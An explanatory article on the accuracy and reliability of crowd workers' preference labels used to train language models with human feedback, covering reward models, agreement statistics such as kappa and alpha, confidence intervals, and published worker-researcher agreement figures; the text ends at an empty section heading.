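# How accurate and reliable crowd workers' labels are for training AI models on feedback

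## What crowd workers label and how the labels train a model

Crowd workers are people paid to label data, by the task or by the hour, usually through an online platform and without special expertise in the subject. Much of their early work was transcribing audio, tagging images and answering surveys. AI developers now also pay them to judge text written by language models, for example by choosing the better of two answers or deciding whether a reply is harmful. Developers then train models on these judgments, so the workers influence how the finished model behaves, including through their mistakes.

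### One task from start to finish

Anthropic, for example, had workers chat with a language model through a web page, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The worker typed a question, a draft to edit, a decision to talk over, or any other request that could be handled in text. The page then showed two responses, A and B, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two. The worker clicked one of a row of buttons ranging from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, then continued the conversation from the chosen response. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

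Each comparison becomes a preference label, which records the response the worker judged better. The researchers discarded comparisons in which the worker chose the weakest preference available and counted the rest equally, so the data doesn't distinguish the remaining strong preferences from mild ones.

Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but they told them that lying isn't helpful and linked to longer guidance with worked examples. In one example, a cat owner who has just got a dog asks how to introduce the two, and the guidance assesses several replies. One asks for a description of the pets, which is friendly but unhelpful. Another offers a link to a pet website, which the worker should distrust because the model had no internet access and often invented addresses. A third cites a made-up statistic and recommends feeding the animals side by side, which is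 bad advice. A fourth falsely claims that the assistant asked its son, who is good with animals. The best reply suggests introducing the animals slowly, giving each its own space, and calling a vet or trainer if there is serious trouble. To judge these replies correctly, a worker needs some knowledge of pets, some suspicion of confident claims, and enough time to think each reply through.

In a second version of the task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful of two responses. In an early trial, Bai and colleagues had asked people to provoke harm but choose the *less* harmful response, which confused some of them and led to errors in the data. The two versions together produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

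When the researchers picked their regular workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each, so one person's habits could noticeably affect it. The researchers chose whom to keep by how well people wrote, on the theory that good conversationalists would be good judges. They did not select for label quality, and when they checked afterwards, workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

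### From choices to a score

Developers first use the workers' choices to train a reward model (Bai and colleagues call theirs a preference model), because the choices cover only the responses that workers saw and so cannot train a chatbot directly. A reward model is a language model adapted to take a prompt and a response and output a single number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to choose.

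The link between numbers and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score rA and response B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, a gap of 1. The formula puts the chance that a worker picks A at 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. The chance is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. Only the gap matters, so scores of 7 and 6 would also give 73%.

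The reward model is trained on pairs of responses for which the workers' choices are recorded. Whenever it gives too little probability to the response that the worker picked, the training procedure adjusts it to widen the score gap in that response's favour. After many thousands of pairs, the scores settle near values that reproduce the workers' choices. The formula also gives the score gap that matches a given rate of choices. If workers pick one kind of answer over another 60% of the time, the scores drift towards a gap of about 0.4 in its favour, whether or not the 60% were right.

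Bai and colleagues checked whether the predicted percentages matched workers' actual choices. The match was very close for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, while a model trained on both kinds of data was slightly underconfident. The score can therefore predict a worker's choice well, but that is not the same as measuring quality. In one test pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The other response explains the Electoral College fluently but incorrectly, giving 270 electors in all and 250 votes needed to win (the real figures are 538 and 270). The reward model scored the second response much higher. Workers may not be to blame, since researchers had written both responses by hand and the reward model had trained only on text from models. Still, in its other confident failures on the same test set, the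 model also scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

### What training does with the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the step that changes the chatbot itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on their results in a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and a language model learned to imitate them. Next they ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, and those rankings trained a reward model. The last step involved no human labelling. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more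 likely. This was then repeated with another prompt.

RLHF replaces the worker's judgment with a model's prediction of it, which can be used to grade responses continuously. Bai and colleagues ran this step on about 506,000 prompts, including 369,000 written by a language model. They subtracted a penalty from the score when the model strayed from its original way of writing, but set the penalty so low that they doubted it mattered much. Roughly every week, over about five weeks, they gave workers the improved model, collected new comparisons, and retrained both it and the reward model. They wanted new labels because the reward model was less reliable at the top of its range, where a higher score did not necessarily mean a better answer.

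Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons. These judges were mainly from the same pool of labellers whose rankings had trained the model, so Ouyang and colleagues also brought in labellers who had produced no training data. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This rules out a model tuned to the quirks of a few individuals, but the model could still have learned mistakes that the new labellers would make too. The paper describes the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its labellers and researchers.

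### Other uses of the same labels

Ranking finished models is another major use of crowd judgments. Bai and colleagues had workers chat with two models at once and converted the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Elo scores and the reward model use the same mathematics, so a difference of 1 in reward equals about 174 Elo points. Workers also compared the best model's responses with those of hired professional writers, and preferred the model's about 57% of the time. The researchers cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from that figure. If workers tend to prefer fluent but false text, this kind of evaluation will have the same bias.

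Crowd workers can also label single responses instead of pairs. A harm classifier learns from examples labeled harmful or harmless and then flags new text. The same examples can also test a system that wasn't trained on them. Bai and colleagues ran their reward model on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a public collection of a few thousand conversations in which each AI reply is labeled harmful or harmless, and it gave the harmful replies clearly lower scores.

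Developers also use human labels to check AI judges, which are language models that label or score outputs in place of a person. They have people and the judge label the same items, then compare the results. Bai and colleagues did this for their reward model, comparing its choices with those of researchers and workers on about 320 pairs. The check is only as good as the human labels, and when the judge and the crowd disagree, somebody still has to find out which is wrong.

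### Accuracy, reliability and two kinds of error

Accuracy is how often a worker's labels match reference labels, which the study treats as correct. A reference label may be a known fact or an expert's verdict. If a researcher has settled 100 comparisons in advance and a worker gives the same answer on 80, the worker's accuracy is 80%. Labelling projects often mix such pre-settled items, or "golden" labels, into the ordinary work to measure accuracy. Bai and colleagues found this method hard to apply to open-ended conversations, where every worker sees different text. Preferences pose a more basic problem, because when workers judge which reply is more helpful, the reference is often just another person's opinion, ideally a better-informed one.

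Reliability is how consistently people label. It can mean that two workers give the same answer on the same item, or that one worker gives the same answer to it twice. Two workers who agree on 90 of 100 comparisons are fairly reliable, but both could be wrong on most of those 90.

An error does more harm when other workers repeat it. Random errors, such as a tired worker clicking B instead of A, tend to cancel out because their direction is unrelated to the content. If each of three workers independently makes such an error on 20% of items, their majority vote is wrong on only about 10%. Shared errors are mistakes that many workers make in the same direction. Bai and colleagues reported that workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, even though this kind of falsehood is easy to catch. Voting makes this problem worse. If 80% of workers prefer the response with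 the broken link, a majority of three will prefer it about 90% of the time. The workers will look reliable because they agree, and the reward model will learn to score responses with invented links more highly.

### Who does the labelling in 2026

About 80% of the data in the Anthropic project came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open platform dating from 2005 on which approved workers pick up small tasks, often for a few cents each. Amazon stopped taking new customers for the platform on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, and in August it announced that the platform would close permanently on 30 September. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) quotes Amazon's closure notice, though the essay itself argues a case, as Kauffman once lived on the platform's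 work and later organised its workers. More than 500,000 people had signed up at one time, but an organiser told Mint, in *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*, that many had already moved to rivals. The article names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer firms recruiting people to train models.

Much of the newer work goes to contractors who have passed a screening, as OpenAI's 40 did. Brokers now screen workers on a large scale. Mercor, Surge, Outlier and others supply AI developers with coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists, usually after an AI system interviews the candidates by video, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. The contractors write difficult prompts, assess a model's reasoning and grade its answers. Mercor alone hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal reported in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A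 dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour there, a poet up to $150, and a video editor up to $45. A dermatologist judging medical answers is an expert annotator, someone with training in the subject, while a video editor captioning clips is closer to the older kind of crowd worker, though better paid.

AI labs seldom publish how much of their feedback comes from each group, so the best available evidence of the shift is financial. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million to roughly $2 billion in the four months to June 2026, according to Bianet. Low-paid work continues, however. A researcher writing for The Conversation interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia and found specialists earning A$400 to A$800 an hour, but most of the ten did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, that normally pay A$6 a day or less. All ten said they were getting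 less work over time and that the work had become harder, though ten people are too few to represent a global workforce.

Some of these labels may come from AI models rather than people. Swiss researchers estimated in 2023 that as many as 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to complete tasks, Mint reports. Better pay and screening have not ended the practice. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI models, and a spokeswoman told Bindley that it had caught some contractors doing this.

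## How to measure agreement and what it says about accuracy

Developers often don't know the right labels for their data, so they pay two or more people to label the same items and measure how often the labels match. Agreement is easy to measure, but people can agree on wrong labels, and they can disagree when nobody has made a mistake.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. If two workers judge the same 200 pairs of responses and pick the same winner in 144, their raw agreement is 72%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people choosing at random would match on about half the pairs.

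Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the standard formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is raw agreement. Pe is chance agreement, the rate at which the workers would match if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If both workers pick response A half the time, Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a raw agreement of 72% gives a kappa of 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

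Cohen's kappa requires exactly two labellers who both labelled every item. On a crowd platform, a dozen people may each label a different slice of the data, and Krippendorff's alpha suits that case better. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

In the formula for alpha, Dₒ is how often two labels on the same item differ, and Dₑ is how often two labels picked at random from the whole dataset would differ. Alpha works with any number of labellers, even if some labels are missing, as long as each item has at least two. On a rating scale, it can also count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

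Fleiss' kappa handles more than two labellers but needs the same number of labels on every item. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted half the labels at random from simulated datasets. Krippendorff's alpha stayed within 1% of the true value on average, while Fleiss' kappa, which discards every incomplete item, was off by more than 20%.

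Cohen's kappa and alpha are usually close when there are two labellers and no missing labels. Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement* that Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each labeller's separate frequencies, while alpha pools the frequencies and adjusts slightly for small samples.

### When a label is rare

Chance correction matters most when one label is rare, which is common in safety work. Suppose two workers each check the same 100 responses for harmful content. Each flags 6, but they have only one flag in common, which leaves 89 responses that neither flags. They agree on 90 of the 100, but a worker who flagged nothing, without reading the responses, would match either of them on 94. By chance alone, the two would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11, and alpha is about 0.12.

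Real data can show a similar pattern. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, report agreement among three PhD students on 14 text-labelling tasks. In four tasks where under 14% of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45. Labels for commercial issues, for example, had 90% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.37, while labels for fiscal policy had 88% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.73.

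A low kappa on a rare label can also be due to chance, because it depends on so few items. If one of the two workers above had flagged one more of the responses that the other flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.11 to 0.26. Nakamura and colleagues give the same warning about alpha in their samples of 100 texts.

Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when a label is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question only 11.8% of the time, and their answers had a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85. But AC1 can also be high when the labels are bad. The two workers above would score 0.89, and two people who each flagged 6% of responses at random would score about 0.87. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the most favorable one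 afterwards.

They also recommend reporting agreement about which responses are harmful (positive agreement) and which are harmless (negative agreement), because these figures are easier to interpret. The two workers flagged responses as harmful 12 times in total, and 2 of those flags (one from each worker) fell on the same response, so positive agreement is 17%. The same calculation for unflagged responses gives a negative agreement of 95%.

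### From agreement to accuracy

For a two-way choice with a right answer, it is possible to estimate accuracy from agreement alone. Suppose two workers are each right with probability p, and one worker's errors are unrelated to the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that labellers in an OpenAI project on summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. If two workers choose between two options, and each is independently right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72% therefore implies an accuracy of about 83%. Agreement of 60% would imply 72%, and agreement of 90% would imply 95%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because two workers disagree when only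 one of them is wrong. An accuracy of 17% would also produce 72% agreement, so the calculation assumes that workers are right more often than wrong.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. Methods that rank several labellers without known answers often rely on it too. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that the assumption may roughly hold for advisers who did not communicate. Crowd workers seldom confer, but they read the same text under the same instructions, so they can make the same mistakes.

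Suppose that 10% of comparisons contain a fluent false statement that fools every worker, so they all agree on the wrong answer. For overall agreement to be 72%, workers must be right about 81% of the time on the rest, which makes their true accuracy 73%. The formula would still give 83%. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may also raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

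The estimate is also too high when some items are harder than others. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) consider an extreme case in which people always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. If the labels on easy items are right, 72% agreement means that 44% of the items are easy. Workers get all of those right and, by chance, half of the other 56%, so their accuracy is also 72%. For workers of equal skill, then, 83% is better treated as a ceiling than as an estimate.

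Pooling votes can help show whether disagreement comes mostly from independent errors or from coin flips on hard items. If errors were independent, a majority of three workers who are each right 83% of the time would be right 92% of the time, and agreement with a researcher would rise from 72% for one worker to about 78% for the majority. If all the disagreement came from coin flips, pooling would not help. Stiennon and colleagues found a rise from 72% to 77%, close to what independent errors would produce. This result can't rule out mistakes that workers and researchers share.

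Some questions have no right answer. If 70% of workers prefer detailed replies, 30% prefer short ones, and all of them report their own taste perfectly, two workers picked at random will agree 58% of the time. The formula will then give an accuracy of 70%, although nobody has made a mistake. People who find two responses equally good will also often disagree if they have to choose. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data, with "no preference" as an option. Agreement was 59% when only identical answers counted, and 81% when "no preference" counted as compatible with either choice.

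For these reasons, no level of kappa guarantees that a dataset's labels are accurate. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe a case where two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.8, well above the customary threshold of 0.67. Under their model, as many as 125 of those 900 agreements could be the result of random guessing. In another case, five people agree unanimously on 660 of 1,000 items. Kappa is only about 0.64, but at least 95% of the unanimous agreements did not come from guessing, because five people guessing at random rarely all choose the same label. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, likewise conclude that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality dataset.

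### Experts' labels are uncertain too

Comparing workers' labels with an expert's can expose errors that the workers share, unless the expert makes them too. But an expert's label is still a judgment. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication specialists rated the same conversations and sometimes disagreed for good reasons. The researchers concluded that expert ratings should not count as ground truth, and used the median of the three ratings as their reference label.

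An expert's mistakes distort a worker's measured accuracy in a predictable way. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for people checking a model's answers, and it applies equally to experts checking workers:

measured accuracy = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the worker's true accuracy, s is the chance that the expert accepts a right answer, and f is the chance that the expert accepts a wrong one. If an expert judges both right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time, a worker who is right 80% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Even a perfect worker would score only 90%. If the worker and the expert tend to make the same mistakes, measured accuracy can instead be too high.

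Agreement between experts should therefore be reported alongside agreement between workers and experts. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of two-way choices. If a worker agrees with an expert on 74% of these choices, that figure alone suggests that about a quarter of the worker's labels are wrong. The 82% makes it possible to correct for the experts' own errors, and if the worker's errors are also independent, the worker's true accuracy is 80%.

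The comparison is just as useful for AI judges. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an AI judge to label what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. The judge's kappa with an expert was a modest 0.52, but two experts reached only 0.54. Much of the disagreement evidently came from the difficulty of the labeling task itself.

Both figures should describe agreement with a single expert. The average of several experts' ratings is less noisy than any one expert's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, the kappa for a trait called "Endorse" was 0.40 between two experts and 0.65 between the model Claude and the average of the two. The researchers caution that this does not mean the model outperformed the experts.

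### Putting a confidence interval on agreement

A few hundred items leave considerable uncertainty. Raw agreement is a simple proportion, and the textbook 95% interval for a proportion a on n items is a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found it too narrow for small samples. In simulations with 100 items, it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It also breaks down at the extremes: if two workers agree on all of 20 items, it has no width at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval among others, and SciPy, a free Python library, can calculate it. With z = 1.96, its limits are

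(a + z²/2n ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 agreements out of 20, the confidence interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 144 out of 200, it runs from 65% to 78%. Even if errors are independent, applying the accuracy formula to the second interval only narrows accuracy to between 78% and 87%.

Confidence intervals for kappa and alpha need a different method, the bootstrap. From a set of 200 items, a computer draws 200 at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the labels on each item together, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this at least 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap worked well in simulations by Zapf and colleagues, especially with 200 items. They advise against the standard formula-based interval for Fleiss' kappa. They also tested Krippendorff's own resampling procedure, which some statistical software uses. With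 samples of 100 items, its intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

The bootstrap shows that kappa in the harmful-content example is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. About 37% of the resampled sets omit the only item that both annotators flagged, and kappa then falls below zero. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a kappa of 0.25 likewise had an interval that included zero, although pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time. Even with more balanced labels, the experts' kappa of 0.40 on "Endorse" had an interval from 0.04 to 0.64 with 60 items.

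These methods treat items as independent. When several comparisons come from the same conversation, they are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole conversations. Otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow.

### What a report on label quality should state

- Who the labellers were, what written definitions they applied, whether they worked separately, and how many labels each item received.
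- The number of items that more than one person labelled, and how the researchers chose them. A random sample describes the dataset, while a sample of easy cases makes it look better than it is.
- Raw agreement and one chance-corrected statistic chosen in advance, each with a confidence interval, and how the calculation treated ties and missing labels.
- How often labellers used each label, with positive and negative agreement if one label is rare.
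- Whether the figures describe single labels or pooled ones. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, one annotator's grades had an alpha of 0.57, while a different reliability measure gave 0.80 for the average of the panel.
- Where the reference labels came from, and how often experts agreed with each other on the same items that the crowd labelled.
- The results of checking some items by hand against sources or known facts. The check should include items on which everyone agreed, because shared errors never show up as disagreements.

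## How often workers agreed with researchers in feedback projects

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic measured how often workers agreed with them in four early projects that trained language models on human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully and to summarise text. The other three are OpenAI's later work on summaries, its InstructGPT project and Anthropic's chat assistant. The models were much weaker than today's, but developers have since published far less about their labellers.

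| Project | What people chose | Chance | Two workers | Worker and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Happiest of 4 story continuations | 25% | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of 4 summaries | 25% | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of 2 summaries (one subset) | 50% | – | 77% | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of 2 summaries (training data) | 50% | 72% | 73% | – |
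| Ouyang and colleagues | Better of 2 responses (screened labellers) | 50% | 72.6% | – | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Better of 2 responses (unscreened labellers) | 50% | 77.3% | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues | More helpful, or more harmful, of 2 chat replies | 50% | – | 63% | – |

### What the researchers measured

Ziegler and colleagues bought their labels through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A worker read the start of a story, or a post from the forum site Reddit, and picked the best of four continuations or summaries. Two researchers later labelled 100 items that five workers had already judged. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a worker agreed only about 40% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between researchers and workers, but the detailed results in its appendix show that these are the rates between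 two workers.)

On stories, workers agreed with a researcher more often than with each other, as they would if everyone had the same goal but the workers made more random errors. On summaries, workers agreed with each other more often than with a researcher, which suggests that they shared an idea of a good summary that the researchers did not hold. The researchers suspected that some workers were mainly checking whether a summary copied the original text. The rates of agreement between researchers and workers have a margin of error of about 5 points, so neither gap is conclusive.

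Scale's quality control may have contributed. The company taught the task to a few trusted workers, collected items on which they agreed, and mixed these into the freelancers' work as a test. It dropped freelancers who did badly. This filter selects people who think like the trusted workers, even if the trusted workers have misunderstood what the researchers want.

For its next summary project, OpenAI trained labellers on the researchers' answers and kept the labellers who agreed with the researchers often enough. Stiennon and colleagues report 77% agreement between labellers and researchers on the comparisons that researchers had labelled most, where both summaries came from the same small model. They estimate 73% agreement for the whole training set. Both figures leave out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, so they don't measure how often people disagreed over whether there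 was any difference.

On the first set, labellers matched researchers more often (77%) than researchers matched each other (73%). The gap is smaller than its standard error, so it may be due to chance. It could also be real, because a trained labeller who does the task all day may apply the researchers' criteria more consistently than a researcher who does it occasionally. If errors were independent, the two rates would imply that a researcher was right 84% of the time and a labeller 90%.

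The InstructGPT figures measure agreement between labellers, not how often labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers. The closest figure is the soft cutoff of 75% agreement with researchers that Ouyang and colleagues used to choose labellers for the training data. It applied both to ranking responses and to flagging sensitive text. They did not screen a second group, hired only to evaluate the finished models, yet its members agreed with each other more often than the screened labellers did. This doesn't prove the screening was useless, because the instructions put helpfulness first for training labels but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations, and the two groups may also have judged pairs of different difficulty.

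Anthropic's 63% is the lowest of the two-way results, even though the data leaves out workers' weakest preferences. With about 320 items, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 68%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap with OpenAI's summary project. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor compared with OpenAI's.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

People agree less often on the best of four summaries than on the better of two, and correcting for chance does not remove the difference. Suppose two people agree that two summaries are good and two are bad, but choose at random between summaries of similar quality. When they pick the best of the four, they match 50% of the time. When they compare the summaries two at a time, they match on all four pairs that contain a good and a bad summary and on half of the other two pairs, so they match 83% of the time overall.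 Correcting for chance gives 0.33 for picking the best of four and 0.67 for comparing pairs, even though the people and the summaries are the same. After the same correction, the 61% agreement between researchers in OpenAI's first summary project, which used the best of four, and the 73% in its second, which used pairs, both come to just under 0.5, but this does not show that the two groups of researchers were equally consistent.

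Agreement also depends on how close the responses are in quality, even when the number of options is the same. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, two researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same fully trained model, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from 65% to 85%, depending on skill as well as how close the summaries were. That range is wider than the gap between Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 77%. A developer can therefore raise its agreement rate just by comparing good responses with bad ones, although such comparisons teach a strong model little.

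Anthropic's pairs were probably hard to judge. Many came from a system that generated up to about 16 responses and used an early reward model to choose among them, which removes most of the obviously bad ones. The reward model also predicted workers' choices less accurately when both responses had high scores. A fall in agreement as models improve may therefore reflect harder choices rather than worse workers.

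The projects also differed in both screening and instructions, so the published figures can't show how much each affected agreement. Ziegler and colleagues gave workers a few lines of instructions and some example answers. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post. Bai and colleagues relied much more on workers' intuitions and chose which workers to keep by how well they wrote. When a question is as broad as "which is better?", one person may favour the more accurate response and another the more complete one. Ziegler and colleagues observed that such differences made consistent labelling difficult even for honest labellers, including themselves.

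Projects also differed in whose view counted as correct. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they themselves judged good, so a labeller who disagreed with them was wrong almost by definition. In Anthropic's project, the worker had written the question and knew what kind of help they wanted, while a researcher had to work it out from the conversation. The worker might well be right in a disagreement about which recipe was more useful, but whoever had clicked on a web link would be the better judge of whether it worked. InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged responses to requests from OpenAI's customers, so labellers and researchers were both guessing what the customers had wanted.

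The 63% measures how often workers agreed with researchers, not how often workers were right. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, as the summary project suggests, and the two groups' errors were independent, the workers' accuracy would be about 69%.

Agreement also depends heavily on the conditions of measurement, including whether people discuss their choices. Agreement between Stiennon and colleagues rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Some of their disagreements must have been oversights that a colleague could point out, though people may also have given way to each other. The 95% figure indicates how much disagreement discussion can settle, but it is not comparable with agreement among people who worked alone.

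### How a reward model can match researchers better than workers do

Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it was trained on the workers' choices. This can happen because training averages over labels from many similar comparisons, so workers' random errors tend to cancel, much as they do in a majority vote on a single comparison.

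If researchers are right 84% of the time and workers 69% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 63% of comparisons. A reward model that is right only 75% of the time, with errors also independent, would agree with the researchers on 67%.

The InstructGPT project offers some indirect support. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. The project's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller's choice did.

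Anthropic's result is still weak evidence that reward models correct errors in the workers' labels they are trained on. The difference was slight, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 or so comparisons were a poor sample, because the reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that workers share, and the reward model agreed with the workers more than with the researchers. To find such errors, a developer would need to check who is right on the comparisons where the workers and the reward model both disagree with the researcher.

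### Agreement in newer datasets

Datasets from 2025 and 2026 mostly report how often annotators agree with each other, and the rates are similar to older ones even when the annotators are experts. In *TaP*, which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students compare 300 pairs of Chinese responses, with ties allowed, and any two students agreed 77% to 80% of the time. The researchers note that earlier work commonly reports 60% to 75%. However, their responses came from 65 models of very different sizes, and they deliberately picked dissimilar ones, which should make the better response easier to spot. The students' labels also served only as a check, since the labels in the dataset come from GPT-4.

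Longer texts are harder to judge consistently. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, each judged by three experts from a pool of 16. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and science and technology (0.48), and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35), where taste plays a larger part.

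The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, and describes its own model's 65.7% as reassuring in comparison. If the final label is the majority of three votes, that limit is right only if workers disagree because they guess at random on hard pairs. If they disagree because of independent errors, a perfect model would match the label about 92% of the time. Three votes per pair can't distinguish the two cases, because both would produce the same share of unanimous votes. A developer who accepts the 71.4% limit may therefore stop improving a model too early.

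In other datasets, workers answer several questions about the same responses, and their answers can be much more reliable for some questions than for others. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of 1,350 pairs of responses from AI agents that handle private information, reports 78.1% agreement on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.61. Agreement on whether a response leaked information was almost the same, at 78.4%. For whether a response left out something it should have included, agreement was 75.8%, but kappa was only 0.12.

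The paper attributes the low kappa largely to this label's rarity, since annotators used it for just 16.5% of responses. But the low kappa also reflects real disagreement, because when one annotator marked an omission, another did too only about 27% of the time. A likely reason is that annotators saw only the two responses and not the files and messages the agent had read, so they often couldn't know what was missing. The majority label agreed with the researchers' reference labels better than one would expect from the kappa, which makes it more useful than any single annotator's answer.

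The highest agreement was a weighted kappa of 0.89, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for NVIDIA's open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. The companies that supplied them required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for coding, and fluency for other languages. Three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores, so a −3 against a 3 lowers it far more than a 1 against a 2.

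The researchers calculated this figure after filtering the labels for agreement. For each pair, they kept the three scores that were closest together, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. If three people chose among the six scores at random, their scores would fall within 2 points of each other on 28% of pairs. On those pairs alone, even these random scores would have a weighted kappa of about 0.8.

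NVIDIA's annotators were not guessing, because reward models trained on their labels scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, about 10 points above the previous best. But the 0.89 describes only the labels that remained after filtering, so it can't be compared with the 0.4 to 0.6 in the other datasets or used to estimate how often two annotators would agree on a new pair. That comparison or estimate would require the agreement before filtering and the share of pairs that the filter removed.

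A weighted kappa also depends on how widely annotators spread their scores. NVIDIA's kappa is 0.86 for languages other than English and about 0.90 for the rest, but a rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that annotators disagreed by about the same amount in both groups. The multilingual scores lay closer to the middle of the scale, so the same disagreements lowered kappa more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company supplying the other annotators may have trained them to give stronger judgments.

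### What developers disclose

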